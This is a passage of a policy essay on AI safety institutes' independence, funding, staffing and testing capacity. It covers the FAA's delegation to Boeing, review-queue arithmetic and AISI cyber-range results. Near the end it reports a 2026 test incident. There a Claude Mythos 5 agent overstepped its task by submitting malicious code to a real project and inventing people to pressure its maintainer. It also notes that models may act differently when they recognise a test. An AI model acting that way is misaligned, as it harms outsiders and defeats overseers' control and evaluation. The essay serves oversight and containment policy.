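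Fixed terms are still possible but no longer guarantee anyone's job. They mainly force a president who wants someone out early to fire them openly. Separate funding has the weakness seen at the consumer finance bureau. A columnist at Above the Law suggested cutting off an agency's money if the president fired more than six of its people, but admitted the idea had problems. A president who disliked the agency might welcome the cut.

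A duty to publish would probably work better. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has never questioned general rules on agency procedures. Congress could therefore require the agency to publish an unclassified summary of every evaluation by a fixed date and send the full version to its committees. The president could still fire the director, but Congress and the public would notice if a report was missing.

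Inspectors general audit departments from the inside and report to both Congress and the department's head. They could check whether anyone had altered a result. The Commerce Department's inspector general investigated the statement about Alabama and found that the White House had pressed for it. But presidents can remove inspectors general too. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

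Congress could also make the testers independent of the president, as long as they had no power over companies. In *Slaughter*, the Court distinguished executive power from work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress to legislate. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, does this kind of work. The leaders of Congress appoint its director for a four-year term, and the president has no say. In 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and had chosen the director, the office still forecast that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance.

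A similar office for AI could publish its finding on day 12 whether or not the president liked it, but it might struggle to get access to the model. Congress could use subpoenas, but the executive branch would have to enforce any fines, and the intelligence agencies might refuse to share information. The office also couldn't stop the release. So a single American body probably can't have both the power to block a model and firm protection from the president. Congress could get some of each by creating two bodies, one to test models and publish the findings and the other to decide whether to block a release.

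### Boeing's employees and the FAA

Companies can influence a regulator that depends on them for information, even if they don't control its budget or leaders. For example, the FAA relied on Boeing's employees to check the 737 MAX.

The FAA used to pick individual engineers at manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf, and they dealt directly with its staff. From 2009 Boeing chose and managed these engineers itself. It had about 1,500 of them, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised the arrangement. The FAA also handed over more of the work as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing was responsible for 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans at first, and for 79 of 91 by November 2016.

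The flight-control system, MCAS, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 the company's engineers extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It could act on a reading from a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not get a full account of these changes. In both crashes, the system was responding to a false sensor reading.

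An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House Transportation Committee found in its 2020 final report that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in the company's favour. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide what training pilots need.

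A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020 as an effective part of a system with a good safety record. Abandoning it would also have been expensive. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA now has to approve the individual company employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines.

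AI oversight could develop in a similar way if evaluators work inside developers, as Amodei proposes. The 737 MAX case suggests that who manages the evaluators matters more than where they work. An AI agency could follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which employs its resident inspectors itself and limits how many years they can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

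It would also need enough expertise to repeat some of the tests itself. A frontier developer could make a mistake like Boeing's without being dishonest. If it updated the model on day 25 without realising that this weakened a safeguard, the evaluators' results would be for the earlier version.

### Hiring people from the companies

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to repeat those tests have worked for a frontier developer. An agency that refused to hire them would have to rely on the developers' own explanations. But former employees may own shares in a developer, feel loyal to old colleagues or hope to go back.

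Owning shares is the most serious of these conflicts and probably the easiest to fix. A tester who owns part of Anthropic could profit when OpenAI's model fails as well as when Anthropic's passes, so it isn't enough to keep that person away from Anthropic's models. They should sell the shares, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. American officials already can't work on matters that affect their own finances, and those who have to sell assets to comply can postpone the capital gains tax.

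Staff who may feel loyal to old colleagues should recuse themselves, meaning they stay out of decisions about a former employer. American officials generally have to do this for a year. The rule can leave an institute short of testers because the field has so few companies. If three of an institute's four biology experts came from the same developer, only the fourth could test its models. The other three could still help design tests that the institute uses on every developer's models, provided they didn't grade their former employer's results.

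People's hopes of a future job are harder to deal with, and the evidence on how much these hopes matter is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had often been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because a difficult case showed off their skill. An AI tester might likewise impress a developer by breaking its safeguards.

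An AI oversight agency could adopt a rule from banking. Senior American bank examiners who leave the government must wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. AI developers pay so well that a similar rule might put off good recruits, unless the agency paid former staff during the wait.

Officials should publish such rules before they choose anyone, and apply them equally to every developer. If the unnamed sources are right, the administration disqualified Burns because of past work for a company it disfavoured. Under a published recusal rule, Burns could have run the institute while a deputy took responsibility for testing Anthropic's models.

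### Signs of independence

Outsiders rarely see the pressure on an oversight body, so they have to judge its independence by its actions. The best sign is a published finding that embarrasses the people who fund the body or appoint its leaders. AISI's investigation of its own testing incident is modest evidence of independence, since ministers might have preferred to keep the matter quiet. CAISI's 2025 report found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The report may have been entirely accurate, but it is much weaker evidence of independence because its conclusion suited the administration.

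An institute under political control might criticise a developer that the president dislikes and spare its rivals, so harsh findings about a company aren't enough to show that the institute is independent. Evidence of independence would include applying the same tests to companies on good and bad terms with the government, and publishing the results equally quickly.

Other signs are visible even in a year when the testers find nothing alarming:

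- The body publishes on a timetable and gives a reason for any report it withholds.
- It names everyone who saw a report before publication and lists the changes they requested.
- Its director can disagree with a minister or a developer in public and keep the job.
- Staff who leave are free to criticise it, apart from revealing genuine secrets.

CAISSI could adopt the second of these without a new law. If it had done so before its reports stopped, Congress could have seen whether anyone outside the institute had asked for changes to the last reports.

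## Staff, money and speed

An institute that is free to publish whatever it finds may still find little if it has too few people or too little time. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A developer meets the size test in Anthropic's framework by spending $1 billion a year on AI research, a hundred times CAISSI's budget.

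### What the testing bodies have

AISI has put its own funding at £66 million a year, which roughly fits that ratio. Official staff figures are patchy and count different things:

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | Around a dozen in 2024; several departures since |
| AISI (UK) | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| AI Office (EU) | No separate figure for testing; about €9 million in contracts offered in 2025 for outside technical help on AI safety | More than 140 planned in 2024, in all roles |

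The AI Office's staff total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and only one of its units specialises in AI safety. Britain's AISI spends part of its budget on research and grants, while the American institute, CAISI, can borrow experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. The two institutes therefore probably differ less in testing capacity than in budget, but the gap in capacity is still large.

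According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the June draft of the House bill on frontier AI implied about $100 million a year for the American institute. Even with that much money, the think tank expects staffing to be a bigger problem than computing, although computers that can handle classified material would be expensive. Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. Nguyen and colleagues also call talent the scarcest resource.

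### A queue of models

A small body can quickly fall behind. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and each review takes 30 days, the maximum under the voluntary American scheme. On average, about 2.5 models (30 × 30 ÷ 365) are then in review at once. Two teams, each reviewing one model at a time, can complete at most about 24 reviews a year, so at least six models miss the deadline. This workload is heavy but not unrealistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 systems studied over two years, about half the assumed rate.

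The figure of six is optimistic because it assumes that neither team ever waits for a model. A review that takes the full 30 days has to start on the day the developer submits the model. If submissions come evenly, about 12 days apart, every third one arrives while both teams are busy, and ten models a year go without a finished review. If they come at random, a standard formula from telephone engineering gives about 14.

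| Teams | Models missed a year, even spacing | Models missed a year, random arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |

Rivals often release models within days of one another, so the random column is probably the better guide. Reducing missed models to about two a year takes five teams, which would be reviewing a model less than half the time. A budget committee might see the idle time as waste, although the teams could use it to build new tests.

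Whether developers can release the missed models depends on the law. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework would make the American institute evaluate the most capable models before release, but developers could release a model without penalty if the institute ran out of time, staff or hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". With two teams, between a third and a half of the models in the example would go on sale without a finished review. OpenAI also wants developers to publish the institute's findings and their own response, but an unfinished review might leave them with nothing to publish. A developer that expected a bad result could submit its model in a busy week to reduce the chance of a finished review.

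OpenAI proposes building up the institute first and making evaluation compulsory only once the institute has enough expertise and capacity. This order is sensible, but somebody has to decide when the institute is ready, and the number of releases could rise afterwards.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests either matching the budget to the workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. An extension would help when several releases happen to coincide, but it wouldn't fix a permanent shortage. In the example, six more models arrive each year than two teams can review, so every extension would delay the next review and the queue would keep growing.

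### What a well-staffed institute can find

AISI's latest results show what money and preparation can achieve. Its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for measuring hacking ability), Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy had no intentional way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

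AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to the paper, no model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network before April.

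AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. A team with a suitable test ready can therefore make a major finding in four days, well within a 30-day review. Building the test takes longer. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' work, which supports the argument that people are the main expense.

The conditions matter, however. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out AISI's caveats:

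- AISI had turned the models' safeguards off.
- The network had automatic protection but nobody, human or AI, responding to the intrusion.
- It was small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations also use cloud services.
- AISI had disabled one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

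These conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company would be. But an attacker might do better than the test suggests, because AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a skilled person, and better software tools or a bigger budget could improve the results.

The finding is similar to the one on day 12 of the test case. AISI said it supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra later in November. A developer could dispute such a finding by pointing to the setup error. Testers could then fix the error and rerun the test, which would take days at this speed.

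A second evaluator can help too. The private security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The results may be compatible, since the two evaluators built different targets. But an official who read only one of the reports could misjudge how much protection good defences provide.

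### When a test reached real people

Tests of dangerous capabilities can also cause harm. In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as common practice, because it shows the most a model can do.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It later identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed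 for about three days.

AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. The attack on the software project failed because the maintainer refused the code. According to SC Media, a 24-year-old outsider had warned the maintainer about it, and the agent responded by using a false account to try to discredit the outsider. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance and not a technical barrier.

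AISI was partly at fault. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without exceeding its scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also exceeded their scope in some runs with correct instructions. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

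It seems reasonable to expect people who test hacking models with the safeguards off to contain them, as laboratories must contain dangerous viruses. AISI promised to limit internet access more tightly, use monitoring that can block an action during a test, and design tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its task. Governments could make these measures a condition of any licence to evaluate frontier models. Small private evaluators need such rules more than AISI does, because they may have no security team to notice strange traffic.

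Testers should also have to report their own accidents. AISI voluntarily disclosed the incident a week after discovering it, warned the people affected and said it would seek an independent review by METR. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York apply to developers, not evaluators.

Safety work takes time away from testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and was ready to resume most of its work only around the start of October, about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). At the assumed rate of 30 releases a year, five models would come out during a two-month pause, so a country that relies on one institute needs somewhere else to have them tested.

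### The limits of measurement

More staff would not solve every problem, because models become too capable for existing tests to measure fully. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that they completed nearly all the longest tasks in the set, even though AISI had limited how much text they could process. When a model completes every task, testers learn only the minimum it can do.

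The same thing happened to the simulated networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview had completed both of the networks AISI was then using, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last a lot longer. Models are running out of room to improve on other tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark.

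If the February trend continued, the length of tasks that models can complete would roughly double while AISI built a range that took five months. Testers therefore have to design for models that don't exist yet, and they may make a test too easy or too hard. A test that every model fails is also uninformative, at least until one passes.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. AISI couldn't establish when the agent in the July incident understood that it was dealing with real people. In a follow-up published in October, AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models did attack less, but they remarked more often that they were in a test. Anthropic may have made them safer, or they may just be better at spotting an evaluation. Testers could look for the same behaviour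 in records of ordinary use, but the developer holds those records, so they would need its cooperation or a legal right to see them.

Even an accurate result goes out of date. A developer can update a model or loosen a filter after release, and users can build tools that make the model more capable. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds to determine when a new version needs another evaluation. That makes sense, but the retests add to the queue. If each of the 30 models in the example needed one ten-day retest a year, the body would have a third more work.

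Models with published weights also shorten the time a finding stays useful. The best of them are only months behind the leading closed models. So even if testers confirm that a closed model's safeguards hold, hospitals and banks may have only those months to fix their networks before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

### Remedies and their costs

Higher pay is the most direct remedy for the shortage of testers. Fifty specialists at $500,000 each, again assumed figures, would cost $25 million a year, which is two and a half times CAISSI's budget but a quarter of the sum the House draft implies. OpenAI wants the institute to have the kind of special hiring powers Congress gave the federal semiconductor factory programme, along with temporary postings for AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that such powers speed up hiring but don't close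 the pay gap. Congress would also have to accept some testers earning more than the cabinet secretary in charge of them.

Industry fees could easily cover the cost. If five frontier developers split $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. The fees would have to be compulsory, because a developer that could withhold payment could pressure its tester.

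National laboratories already have staff with security clearances, secure computers and weapons expertise. Using them would be quicker than building the same capacity inside CAISSI, but it would still take time. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that CAISSI's staff would need clearances, and that other agencies have no usable channels yet for feeding classified information into its evaluations. The laboratories also have other work to do, and the public would probably learn less from tests run inside them.

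Shared platforms would save testers from each building the same thing. NIST launched one, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as providing exclusive data to grade models in select areas. If several institutes could use a range like Zero Energy, they could share the work of building it, which took five months. But a mistake like the setup error would then affect everyone's results, and a single leak could spoil the test for all of them, so each institute should keep some tests of its own.

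AI can do some of the work too. AISI used both automated scanning and expert reading to review the records of its 122 runs in July. This is a good use of AI because a person can check whatever the software flags. Letting a model decide what testers will not look at is riskier.

The Institute for Security and Technology also cautions against trying to do everything at once. OpenAI's plan would have the American institute evaluate models, write standards, certify private assessors, coordinate with other agencies and countries, and invent ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. All these jobs need the same few experts. If money is short, evaluation should probably come first, since the standards and certificates depend on knowing how to test.

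### How to tell whether a body has enough capacity

A large budget doesn't prove that a body can do its job, and a small one doesn't quite prove the opposite. Legislators could ask for figures that are closer to the work itself:

- How many reviews did it finish by the deadline, and which tests did it skip to do so?
- For each major danger, does it have at least one working test that no current model has mastered?
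- Can a second team check a serious finding before the planned release? In the test case it would have 18 days.
- If one specialist resigned and another had to stand aside because of a past employer, could it still test for biological weapons?
- How long does it take to notice that a model has acted outside a test? In July the answer was up to three days, and it should be minutes.
- How soon after a major update does it test the model again?

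A body could improve the first of these figures by doing shallow reviews. Planting weaknesses for its reviewers to find would guard against this, and could also catch careless private evaluators. Auditors should run this test in a busy month, when several developers are waiting.
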